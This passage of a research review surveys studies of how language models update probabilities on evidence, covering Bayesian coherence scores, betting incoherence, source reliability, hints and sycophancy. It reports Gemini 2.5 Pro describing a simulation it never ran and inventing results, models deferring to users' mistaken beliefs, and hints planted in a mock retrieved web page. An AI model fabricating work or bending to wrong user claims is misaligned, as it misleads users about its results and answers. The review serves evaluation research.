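Suppose a model underrates the blood test, and gives the disease a probability of 0.40 after a positive printout and the correct 0.030 after a negative one. The 70% reliable clerk then reports "positive". The model could give the clerk's word exactly the right weight, raise its credence in a positive test to 0.546, apply Jeffrey's rule without a slip, and still end up at

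0.40 × 0.546 + 0.030 × 0.454 = 0.232

The correct answer is 0.303. The error comes from how the model handles the blood test, which a tester would know after trying the printout first. Without that check, the model seems to give too little weight to the clerk's report. The problem is worse if the model's answer about the printout changes with irrelevant details of the prompt, because Jeffrey's rule then has no stable conditional probabilities to use.

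### Direction and size

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* introduced a score called the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which needs no answer key. It compares two hypotheses at a time, such as that a speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. The evidence might be that the speaker says, "I prefer reading social observers." The expected update comes from the model's own likelihoods:

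expected update = log(P(evidence|Austen) / P(evidence|Shakespeare))

Each probability is the model's probability of producing the evidence sentence after text that names the author. The observed update is the change in the model's log-odds on Austen against Shakespeare when the evidence sentence comes before that text. Under Bayes' rule, this update equals the log of the ratio of the two probabilities. The coefficient is the correlation between the observed update and that log ratio, here over 6,460 combinations of hypotheses, evidence and earlier conversation.

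The coefficient was 0.477 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters and 0.743 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion. Across all models tested, its correlation with the logarithm of parameter count was 0.906. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues found no such improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, possibly because they measured the size of the errors, which can penalize models that make more confident predictions.

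Correlation has the opposite weakness, because a model that always updated exactly half as far as it should would still get a perfect score of 1. The slope of the observed updates against the expected ones is therefore just as important, and it was only 0.482 for the 15-billion-parameter model. In about 24% of cases, that model updated opposite to the direction its own likelihoods implied.

Some of this shortfall may come from the method. The probability of an evidence sentence depends on its exact wording as well as its meaning, and slopes were lower when the sentences were less likely. The study also covered only small models that had not been trained as assistants. It is good evidence that coherence improves with size in that range, but little evidence about current products.

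*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) applied the coefficient to games. In the simplest game, a model plays repeatedly against an opponent who follows one of two known strategies, and the model sees every move. If the first strategy is to play A 80% of the time and the second is to play it 40% of the time, seeing A should double the odds that the opponent is following the first, whether in round 1 or round 15.

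They measured beliefs both by asking the model and by training a simple classifier to predict the opponent's type from the model's internal activations. The decoded beliefs were closer to Bayesian at first but deteriorated quickly. By round 10, their coefficient was less than half its initial value. In a card game and a game of hidden identities, this happened by the third turn. For Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, the slope started near 1 and then fell below it, so the model's updates were about the right size at first and too small later.

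The correct odds often become lopsided after many rounds, and a small error in a probability near 0 or 1 is a large error in log-odds. This could explain some of the drop in correlation, although random errors alone wouldn't lower the slope. The classifier also used activations from before the model had written anything, so these results don't show how well a model would update if it first reasoned through the history of the game. The results are a good reason for a test of updating to include some evidence taken as certain late in a long conversation.

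### Supporting, conflicting and mixed evidence

The 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that compared supporting and irrelevant passages also included several other kinds of evidence. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy and average stated confidence on science questions and school mathematics problems.

| Passage in the prompt | Science: confidence | Science: accuracy | Mathematics: confidence | Mathematics: accuracy |
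|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 0.670 | 0.740 | 0.078 |
| Supports the right answer | 0.943 | 0.841 | 0.998 | 0.951 |
| Supports it, with added sentences that conflict | 0.945 | 0.847 | 0.949 | 0.777 |
| Reaches the right answer for a bad reason | 0.835 | 0.854 | 0.988 | 0.843 |
| Conflicts with the right answer | 0.827 | 0.572 | 0.931 | 0.023 |

The conflicting passages made GPT-3.5 much more confident in its answers to mathematics questions, although almost all those answers were wrong. This doesn't necessarily show a failure to update, because the confidence refers to whichever answer the model gave. If a passage led it to switch to a wrong answer, it should have become more confident in that answer. Asking about the same hypothesis before and after the evidence avoids this ambiguity.

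The mixed passages are more informative. Kim and colleagues took each supporting passage and added statements contradicting about half its sentences. On the science questions, this had almost no effect on confidence. Kim and colleagues explain the result in roughly this way: a reader who already knew the science could reasonably ignore the contradictions. The model would have no such knowledge of an invented disease.

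They also varied the strength of the evidence, for instance by attributing it to a reputable source or an anonymous post. Stronger evidence generally raised the models' stated confidence but sometimes lowered their accuracy. Both models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are now old, so the experimental designs are more useful than the numerical results.

### Checks that need no answer key

Filbry and colleagues used bets on real forecasting questions to look for incoherence. They checked whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation added up to 1, whether two wordings of the same question got the same answer, and whether a stricter claim was never more probable than a looser one. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed the last check when it gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas region by a certain date, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. Someone could guarantee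 a profit by buying a bet on the first claim from the model and selling it a bet on the second.

When the questions were asked in separate chats, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios. In a single chat, where the model could see its earlier answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro had violations in three of the 30 scenarios and Google's open model Gemma 4 31B in one. Filbry and colleagues counted any discrepancy, however small, as a violation, and a model's answers vary from run to run, so some violations in the separate chats were probably noise.

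Another check concerns how beliefs change on average. Before the doctor in the clinic sees the printout, there is a 34% chance that it will raise the credence in the disease to 0.529 and a 66% chance that it will lower it to 0.030. The average of these is

0.34 × 0.529 + 0.66 × 0.030 = 0.20

which is the doctor's current credence. Someone who expected the average to be higher should already be more confident. A sequence of credences whose expected next value always equals the current one is called a martingale. The total-probability error from the previous section checks this property for a single piece of evidence.

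In 2024, Falck and colleagues tested whether models' predictions formed a martingale in artificial tasks, such as predicting random binary outcomes. They found violations and concluded that language models can't in general be regarded as Bayesian. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues followed up with ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question repeatedly with its earlier answers in its context, and recorded the probability of each option at every step.

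The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, then stabilized. Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers started the list with five answers from separate runs, which suggests that the violations may be temporary, at least in this setting. The researchers note that stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for a martingale. The check also can't show that a model responds to evidence, because a model that ignored all evidence would pass.

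### Exact answers, with and without reasoning

Filbry and colleagues also tested models against exact answers. In their ProteinWorld tasks, a model must identify an invented protein from the results of experiments. The prompt states the starting probabilities, how each protein's attributes are distributed, and how the experiments work, so software can calculate the correct probabilities after every result.

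In one small example, four proteins are initially equally likely. An exact measurement of an attribute gives −1.47. That value practically rules out two of the proteins and is 29 times as probable under one of the remaining two as under the other. The correct probabilities for those two are therefore 0.967 and 0.033. With reasoning switched off, Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 and 0.357. It favored the right protein, but moved its log-odds only about a sixth as far as it should have. With reasoning on, it gave exactly the right probabilities.

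To score a whole set of probabilities, Filbry and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With p for the correct probability of each hypothesis and q for the model's, this is

divergence = sum of p × log(p/q)

The penalty is zero if all the probabilities match. In the example, the answer without reasoning scores 0.967 × log(0.967/0.643) + 0.033 × log(0.033/0.357) = 0.32. The penalty becomes very large if a model nearly rules out a hypothesis that is still plausible, which is appropriate because later evidence can hardly raise a probability that is close to zero.

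Without reasoning, the divergence was large for all five models after only a few experiments. The models also chose which experiment to run next, so bad updates led to poor choices of experiment. By the end, they gave the true protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than an ideal Bayesian agent did. With reasoning, the divergence was close to zero for all three models that could reason, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the ideal agent. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips or cases where a model ran out of space before finishing. The models often used thousands of extra tokens to recheck answers that were already correct.

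In a harder version, no formula gives the answer, so the model has to approximate it by simulation. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's probabilities for four proteins after two experiments.

| Protein | Reference | Reasoning and code | Reasoning only | Reasoning, with an instruction not to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 37% | 10% | 55% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 27% | 85% | 0% |
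| Glycorectin | 22% | 21% | 1% | 45% |
| Luminase | 16% | 15% | 4% | 0% |

Gemini set up the problem correctly every time. When it had no way to run code, it described a simulation that it hadn't run and made up the results. When the prompt told it not to simulate, it reasoned from the average values of the attributes and completely ruled out two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being correct. With access to Python, it wrote a correct simulation and came within about 1.4 percentage points of every reference probability. (Gemma, in contrast, noticed that it couldn't run code and didn't invent a simulation.)

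### How much evidence a belief is worth

A model can give the right probability now and still respond wrongly to the next piece of evidence. For example, two people start out thinking that every bias of a coin is equally likely. One then sees one head in two tosses, and the other sees 20 in 40. Both should now give the next toss a 50% chance of landing heads. If it does, the first person should give the following toss a 60% chance of heads, and the second only 51%.

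Li and colleagues call the current prediction the content of a belief, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. To measure weight, they give a model some old evidence, add m new tosses, and estimate how strongly its answer depends on the proportion of heads in the old evidence (a) and in the new tosses (S). Then

weight = m × a/S

A Bayesian who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more gives the old proportion four times the influence of the new one, so the old proportion's weight is 16 × 4 = 64.

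Li and colleagues presented the 64 tosses either as a record of every outcome or as a summary of the number of heads and tails. Both contain the same information about the coin's bias. Across nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the 64 tosses carried as much weight as 20 to 53 new tosses when presented as a record, and as much as 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

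For example, suppose that 75% of the old tosses landed heads but only 25% of the next 16 did. Ignoring the small effect of the starting assumption, the correct estimate is 65%. Weights of 20 to 53 would give estimates from 53% to 63%, and weights of 9 to 151 would give 43% to 70%.

The weight also depended on the question. For Qwen3.5-397B, a summary of 64 tosses counted as much as 9 new tosses when the question was about the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses, and as much as 25 when it was about the chance of heads on the next toss. An average weight can also hide different strategies. On the question about the next 100 tosses, Qwen3-235B repeated the proportion from the summary in 74% of its answers after seeing new tosses.

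When three of the Qwen models reasoned before answering, most of these differences disappeared. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated the answer from the total, so 64 tosses were given a weight of 58 to 67 in either form. The table shows results for one of these models and three commercial ones on the question about the next toss. The correct weight is 64 in every case.

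| Model | Record | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 63 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Sol, reasoning off | 72 | 39 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, reasoning off | 58 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, lowest reasoning setting | 66 | 66 |

The commercial models did much better than most of the open models without reasoning, though GPT-6 Sol still gave too little weight to a summary. Claude Opus 5.5 always has reasoning available and used it on 98% of the prompts, so its result belongs with those of the reasoning models.

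Reasoning also introduced counting errors. The Qwen models sometimes miscounted a long record and then usually answered from the wrong count. In 183 cases where Qwen3.8-27B's miscount implied a different answer from the true count, the model followed its own count 179 times. A tester who sees only the final probability could mistake these counting errors for a failure to update.

### A reported rate and a conflicting record

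Li and colleagues also replaced the old tosses with a claim about the chance of heads, made by one of the earlier sources, whose past accuracy was 95% or 55%. The new tosses were still certain, so this condition shows how a model weighs direct evidence against a source's claim.

Li and colleagues' reference answer assumes that the source is either right or completely uninformative. If a source claims a 75% chance of heads, the estimate before any tosses should be

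0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.74

for the 95% source, and 0.64 for the 55% source. Now suppose that only 4 of the next 16 tosses land heads. This would be so unlikely at a true rate of 75% that the probability that the 95% source is right falls to about 1%. The estimate should be about 28% with either source, because the tosses now determine almost all of it.

Of the six models that Li and colleagues ran on their own computers, only Qwen3-32B both discounted the unreliable source from the start and dropped a source's claim once the tosses contradicted it. But it discounted the 55% source too little. When the source's claim changed by 10 percentage points, Qwen3-32B's estimate moved by 8.2 points, compared with 5.5 for the reference answer. On the question about the next 100 tosses, Llama 3.1 8B didn't discount the unreliable source and kept the claimed rate whatever the tosses showed.

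With reasoning, the models didn't converge on one method, although they had with counts. After the new tosses, Qwen3.8-27B ignored the source in 54% of its answers. Qwen3-32B most often (46%) calculated the probability that the source was right, as the reference answer does. Qwen3.5-122B most often (47%) mixed the claimed rate with the observed one in proportion to the source's accuracy. This method doesn't lower trust in the source when the tosses contradict the claim.

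### Judgment or arithmetic

Filbry and colleagues conclude that models with suitable tools could already make complex belief updates in scientific discovery. Their results strongly support this for problems where all the probabilities are specified. To turn a page of distributions into a correct simulation, a model has to work out which quantities depend on which, as well as do the arithmetic. A doctor who already had reliable figures for a test might need little from a model beyond this.

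But ProteinWorld gives the model every assumption it needs, so success doesn't show that a model could choose sensible assumptions itself. Filbry and colleagues' other task, a version of Twenty Questions, comes closer to testing that. The model has to guess an animal from yes-or-no answers and supplies its own probability for each answer. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B updated fairly consistently for up to ten questions. But the reference answer also uses the model's own probabilities, so a model that was sure penguins can fly could still do well.

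The experiment with the reported rate separates the two skills better, because the calculations are easy and the models still disagreed about which one to do. Some disagreement is reasonable, since the prompt doesn't say how close to the true rate a reported rate must be to count as accurate. Ignoring tosses that clearly contradict the source is harder to defend, however the prompt is read.

An item can require judgment and still have an exact answer. In the earlier selective-reporting example, a colleague passes on only the positive results from three blood tests, so the credence in the disease should be 0.339, not 0.529. The calculation takes a few lines, but the hard part is noticing that the doctor has learned only that at least one of the three tests was positive.

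A tester can run the printout item and this one without reasoning, with reasoning, and with code. If reasoning or code fixes a model's answer to the printout item, the problem was probably in the calculation. If the model then still answers 0.529 to the item about three tests, it has misinterpreted the report rather than miscalculated. The later tests should use a setting in which the model passes the printout item, since a model that passes with reasoning may fail without it.

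## Second test: one source of varying reliability

In the template item, a clerk says that a patient tested positive. The second test, given to models that have passed the printout item, keeps the clerk's statement fixed and varies only how often the clerk is right. The correct credence that the patient has the disease rises from 0.121 when the clerk is right 30% of the time to 0.441 when the clerk is right 90% of the time.

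Four studies from October 2026 come close to this test. Three vary the source's reliability, and the fourth changes only the wording, from stating a plain fact to reporting what "someone said".

### Hints from a professor, a friend and a dog

Guo and colleagues used four-option questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and added a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)." Other prompts replaced the professor with "my friend" or "my dog". They gave the prompts to three open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters (Qwen 3.5-2B, Gemma 4-E2B and SmolLM3-3B), which reasoned before answering. They ran each prompt 200 to 500 times and counted how often the model chose the hinted option, which could be right or wrong.

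The dog's hint was surprisingly persuasive, raising the log-odds of the named option by an average of 2.40 for Qwen and 2.08 for Gemma. That is enough to take an option from 25% to 79% and 73% respectively. The friend's hint had about the same effect, and the professor's had a larger one (3.86 for Qwen and 3.42 for Gemma).

The average shift was nearly the same for options that started anywhere between 10% and 90%, and the hint left the relative probabilities of the other options mostly unchanged. Bayes' rule prescribes this pattern for a source of fixed accuracy whose errors are evenly spread. But the shift varied a lot between questions, and the dog tended to be most persuasive on the same questions as the friend (a correlation of 0.86 for Qwen). A professor may know more about some subjects than others, but a dog presumably doesn't, so much of this variation must come from the model.

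### Stated accuracy from 0% to 100%

For Qwen and Gemma, Guo and colleagues then replaced the professor with an "independent predictor". They told the models how often the predictor was right and that, when wrong, it was equally likely to choose any of the three wrong options. Every question therefore has an exact reference answer, which is the four-option shift described earlier. The table shows average shifts in log-odds over 200 questions.

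| Stated accuracy | Correct shift | Qwen 3.5-2B | Gemma 4-E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Minus infinity | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% (chance) | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |
| 100% | Plus infinity | 4.41 | 2.10 |

Raising the accuracy from 5% to 95% should add 5.89 to the shift. It added 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma. A straight line fitted across the seven accuracies with a finite correct answer (the five in the table, plus 1% and 99%) should have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The slope is 0.19 for Qwen and 0.04 for Gemma, and the intercept is 3.0 for Qwen and 1.7 for Gemma.

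Qwen is almost exactly right when the predictor is 95% accurate, so a tester who tried only that figure would conclude that it weighs sources well. At 25% accuracy, where the prediction is worthless, Qwen responded as though the predictor were right 83% of the time, and Gemma as though it were right 62%. If a predictor with 5% accuracy names an option that starts at 25%, the option's probability should fall to 5%. The average shift would instead raise it to 81% with Qwen and 60% with Gemma.

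The models can move away from an option when the prompt includes an explicit opinion against it. When the professor thought the answer was "not (X)", the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma. But the models failed to infer from a low accuracy figure that a prediction counts against the option it names.

This experiment measures how often a model gives each answer, which isn't the same as its credence in that answer, so the slopes are hard to interpret exactly. But this weakness doesn't explain the shifts at 25% and below. A worthless prediction shouldn't change a model's credences or, therefore, its choices, and a prediction from a source that does worse than chance should never make the model choose the named option more often. Doubts about the prompt can't explain these shifts either, unless the model had some reason to think the predictor was much better than stated.

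Warnings in words worked better than numbers, but they did not eliminate the effect of the hints. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the log-odds of the named option by about 0.44 in both models. Guo and colleagues also placed hints inside a passage that looked like a page retrieved from the web. In this form, a professor's hint produced a shift of 3.67 in Qwen and 3.60 in Gemma. Warning that the passage was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its suggested answer reduced the shift to 1.71 in Qwen and 2.06 in Gemma.

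Training may be one cause. Guo and colleagues trained a tiny model on 800 artificial questions with hints from two sources, one informative and one worthless, until it gave the worthless source almost no weight. They then rewarded it for choosing the hinted answer, regardless of which source gave the hint. Afterwards, the worthless source had a substantial effect. A chat model might learn to do the same if its training rewards agreement, but the experiment can't show that this happened to Qwen or Gemma.

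### Stronger models and stated accuracy

Running each prompt hundreds of times is expensive, so that study used small models. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested four much stronger ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Sycophancy here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly, added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong option, and recorded how often the model switched to it.

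In one experiment, the sentence came from a source that was right 20, 50 or 90% of the time. The models switched more often as the accuracy rose, so they use the figure. We can't tell whether they use it correctly, because the right choice also depends on how sure the model was beforehand.

Suppose a model answers a question with ten options, and a source that is right 90% of the time then names an option the model had rejected. If the source's errors are evenly spread, the odds on the named option should rise 81-fold. A model that was 95% sure of its own answer, with the other 5% spread evenly, should now assign a probability of 66% to its answer and 31% to the source's, so it shouldn't switch. A model that was only 80% sure should switch, because the probabilities become 29% for its own answer and 65% for the source's. Two models could therefore switch at very different rates and both be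 updating correctly.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how models treat sources that are worse than chance. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, so a source that is right 20% of the time usually does better than guessing, and a model can reasonably give it a little weight.

Shapira and colleagues also varied who made the claim, without giving figures for reliability. Experts, textbooks and lookup tools changed the models' answers far more often than the user did, and the user changed them more often than an unnamed third party did. When the user and a more credible source backed two different wrong options, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's option. A user who reported what a lookup tool had returned was nearly as persuasive to most models as the tool itself. Like the clerk in the template, the user could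 have copied the result wrongly, so the models should have been at least a little less confident in it.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether models agree with users to please them. They told the models in some prompts that only a private grader would see the answer, and in others that the user would see it and could respond. The user's wrong belief had about the same effect in both cases. The models could distinguish the two cases, since they did so in a separate task where the difference affected their score. This suggests that models treat a user's opinion largely as evidence but give it too much weight. If so, a test that varies a source's reliability measures some of the same behaviour as a test of sycophancy.

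### Less deference, less updating

A model that resists users may also resist good evidence. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted a position when the user held it and when a trustworthy source did. In this comparison, the model had previously answered half of the questions wrong, and for those questions the claim pointed to the right answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's 27%. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%.

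These figures don't clearly show which model updates better. Opus 5 looks far better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also responded less to reliable sources, and the gap between its two rates was only 6 points, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5. The rates also combine helpful changes with harmful ones, and Opus 5 may have been surer of its first answers.

Comparing a single model before and after an intervention removes some of the difference in initial confidence. Shapira and colleagues added instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user. In two open models, they also tried steering, which adjusts the model's internal activations as it runs. Where these measures reduced deference to users, they also reduced responsiveness to trustworthy sources. The correlation between the two reductions was 0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones.

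They also looked for the weights responsible for giving in to users in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Using 512 examples in which a model had given in, they estimated which weights most supported that behaviour, excluded those that seemed important for ordinary answers, and set 1,000 of the rest to zero, or about one weight in ten million. On new questions, Llama then gave in 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, and its other abilities were largely intact.

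The examples used to select the weights did not involve outside sources, but the change also weakened the response to reliable sources. The average shift in Llama's log-odds fell from 6.14 to 2.86 when such a source pointed to the right answer, and from 6.49 to 3.88 when it pointed to a wrong one. Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection using only examples with reliable sources, and about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85%, so the two behaviours share some weights but not all.

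They treat the weaker response to reliable sources as a loss, and it did mean that Llama corrected fewer of its mistakes. It is less clear whether it made Llama worse at updating, because a smaller response can be closer to what the evidence justifies. If a source is right 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, it justifies a shift of 3.3 to 3.6 on questions with four or five options. Llama's original shifts were nearly twice that, and the reduced ones were closer. This comparison is rough, because some of the sources were experts or textbooks with no stated accuracy, and a model's raw probabilities tend to exaggerate shifts.

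### Knowing which source is better and using it

A model that ignores a source's record may have failed to read it, or may have read it correctly but not used it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, distinguished between these possibilities in 13 models. In a typical story, one observer reports that a binder is in the upper cabinet and another reports that it is in the lower one. The prompt lists how each observer's last eight reports compared with the facts. One observer was right seven times and the other four times.

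In separate conversations, the model had to say which observer had the better record and which location the evidence supported. Zhang and colleagues then swapped the two records and changed nothing else. The swap effect is the resulting change, in percentage points, in how often the model chose the location favoured by the observer whose record improved. The table gives the results on 300 stories for the models that almost always recognized the better record.

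| Model | Recognized the better record | Swap effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

GPT-6 Sol reversed its choice every time, and Qwen3.8-27B never did. Misreading the records can't explain the low scores, because the effect for Qwen3.5-27B was still 0.7 points in the stories where the model identified the better observer both before and after the swap.

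However, recognition was less complete than these percentages suggest. When both observers had the same record, Qwen3.5-27B never recognized the tie. GPT-5.4 recognized it 83% of the time when both had been right four times, but only 4% of the time when both had been right seven times. GPT-6 Sol recognized 99% of ties. Some models may have learned to pick the larger number without forming much of an estimate of either observer's reliability.

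The swap effect shouldn't be read as a score out of 100. Zhang and colleagues don't set a correct value for it, because a reader can update correctly and still have a swap effect of zero. Each story contains a trusted record of where the binder was two hours before the reports. Suppose this record leaves a reader 90% sure that the binder is still in the upper cabinet. If we take the observers' track records at face value, the better observer's report multiplies the odds of the location it names by 7, and the other observer's report has no effect. The reader's credence in the upper cabinet should then be 98% if the better observer says "upper" and 56% if the better observer says "lower". The reader would choose the upper cabinet both times, so the swap effect would be zero even though the swap changed their credence by 42 points.

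A tester can avoid this problem by asking for a probability instead of a choice. Starting from even odds would also help, because any sensible use of the records should then reverse the choice.

### Making a model use the record

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could make a source's record matter more without adding any evidence. They gave three Qwen models all 500 stories with different additions just before the final question. The table shows the swap effect in percentage points.

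| Addition to the prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length to the ledger | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The relevant facts again, in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, as a ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The ledger and a rule for weighing evidence | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Repeating the facts was enough for the records to influence the two larger models. This is the best evidence in the study that ignoring the records at first was a mistake, because a reader who had considered them and decided that other evidence outweighed them would have no reason to change their mind on reading the same facts again.

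Organizing the facts as a ledger made little further difference to the swap effect, but the rule increased it substantially. The rule told the models to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the time of the events. Some of the increase may therefore come from the models simply following that instruction, and without a correct answer we can't say whether 65 points is too much or too little. The 9-billion-parameter model barely responded to the records under any treatment, although the rule made it more sensitive to whether two reports came from separate evidence. All three models answered every question correctly when a trusted record settled the answer, with or without the additions.

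This suggests two controls for a test of updating. One is to ask the model, in a separate conversation, how often the clerk is right. The other is to repeat the audit's figures immediately before the question. If the repetition changes the model's answer, its answer to the original item depended partly on where the audit appeared in the prompt.

### A fact and something someone said

In ordinary conversation, the only sign that a claim is uncertain may be that someone else made it. Jhang tested this with 240 short situations based on image captions. Each had a hypothesis, an extra sentence that made it more likely, and another that made it less likely. Wet ground and open umbrellas, for instance, suggest that it has rained, but a water-splashing festival nearby makes that less certain. The prompt introduced the extra sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said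 that".

The study covered 15 configurations (a model with particular settings), from small open models to OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. When they "learned" the sentence, all 15 changed their answers in the expected direction, by an average of 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points. When "someone said" it, the answers moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less in 13 of them. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b, where the 0.9-point difference could have been chance, and Qwen3.5-4B, where the answers moved very slightly more.

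Human annotators had labelled only the direction of each update, so there is no reference answer for its size, and the prompt gives no clue to who "someone" is. But Jeffrey's rule does put a condition on the relation between the two versions. Let E be the extra sentence. If the report bears on the hypothesis only through E, the movement after the report should be a fixed fraction of the movement after learning E for certain:

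fraction = (new P(E) − old P(E)) / (1 − old P(E))

For gpt-6.1-sol, the average movement was 25.3 points for a learned sentence and 19.9 for a reported one, a fraction of 0.79. This discount would be right if the report raised the model's credence in the sentence from 0.20 to 0.83. For OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, the fraction was 0.76, which would be right for a rise from 0.20 to 0.81. These are rough averages over many different sentences. Two more questions, about the probability of E before and after the report, would complete the test by showing whether each model's discount matched its own opinion of the report.

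In the seven configurations of the original study and its first extension, Jhang found that reporting a sentence also caused more answers to move in the wrong direction. The share of wrong-way movements rose from 14.6% to 17.3% for Qwen3-8B, from 16.3% to 22.1% for OLMo-2-7B, and from 9.2% to 11.7% for gpt-6.1-sol. Jhang concludes that reporting does more than shrink the movement. That may be right, since a reader could take "someone said" as a hint that the claim is false. But noise would also produce some of this effect, because it reverses small movements more often than large ones. If the noise in a before-and-after difference has a standard deviation of 7 points, as in the earlier example, an update that should move the answer by 10 points will go the wrong way about 8% of the time. If the true movement is only 7 points, this rises to 16%, even though the report never counts against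 the claim. Repeating each prompt would separate the two explanations.

### One estimate or five

Jhang also compared two ways of asking for a probability. In the direct format, the model gave one probability. In the other, it gave five estimates and weighted each by how likely it thought that estimate was, and Jhang took the weighted average. This second format was meant to avoid answers near 0 or 100%.

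| Model | Answers at or beyond 5% or 95%: one estimate | Same: five estimates | Average movement: one estimate | Same: five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 points | 10.7 points |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 points | 6.3 points |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 points | 22.8 points |

Asking for five estimates instead of one reduced extreme answers in all 15 configurations, but it also hid much of the updating in the small models. Qwen3-8B's answers moved less, and they moved the wrong way after 34% of the strengthening sentences, compared with 14% with a single estimate. A tester who asked for five estimates would think the model was far less responsive to evidence than a tester who asked for one.

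The weights contain useful information for most models. In 14 of the 15 configurations, the estimate with the highest weight moved further in the right direction than the weighted average, which moved further than a plain average of the five estimates. For Qwen3-8B, these movements were about 14.0, 10.7 and 8.3 points. OLMo-2-7B was the exception, and its highest-weighted estimate moved by only 5.5 points.

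A simpler remedy is to have the model reason before it answers. When two older OpenAI models wrote two to four sentences of reasoning before giving one probability, extreme answers fell from 13% to 9% for GPT-4o mini and from 18% to 11% for GPT-4.1 mini. The models also became better at telling strengthening sentences from weakening ones. It therefore makes sense for the clerk items to keep using single stated probabilities, with the same format at every reliability, because a change of format could look like a change in how much weight the model gives the clerk.

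### Measurements still missing

The studies differ most in what they can say about the size of an update.

| Study | What varied | What it measured | Correct size known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Stated accuracy, 0 to 100% | How often the model chose the named option | Yes |
| Shapira and colleagues | Stated accuracy (20, 50 or 90%) and type of source | Whether the answer changed, plus log-odds in two open models | No |
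| Zhang and colleagues | Which of two sources had the better record | Which claim the model chose | No |
| Jhang | "You learned" or "someone said" | Stated probability before and after | No, only the direction |

Only the first study compares the size of a model's response with a norm, and its models are very small by current standards. Its main finding, that models still give credence to sources that are right no more often than chance, may not hold for frontier models. The other studies give some reason to expect them to do better. All four commercial models tested by Shapira and colleagues took stated accuracy into account, and GPT-6 Sol always followed the source with the better record. But GPT-5.4 almost ignored the same records, so large commercial models don't always take a source's record into account. Zhang and colleagues ran the open models without reasoning and the commercial ones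 on their providers' settings, so the contrast between them may be due as much to reasoning as to size.

Among larger models, the experiment with reported coin rates comes closest to a measurement against a norm. In it, Qwen3-32B discounted a 55% source too little. The weaker observers in the stories by Zhang and colleagues performed at chance, with four of eight reports correct, but none of the four studies compared the weight a frontier model gives to a source at or below chance against a norm. Testing this with the 50% and 30% clerks in the template would now take little compute, because a model that states probabilities doesn't need 500 runs per question.

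None of the four studies elicits all the quantities in Jeffrey's rule either. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues, the source states the answer directly, so there is no separate evidence claim E. Zhang and colleagues ask for choices rather than probabilities. Jhang comes closest, asking for the probability of H before the update, after the report and after learning E, but doesn't ask for the probability of E or for the probability of H if E is false.

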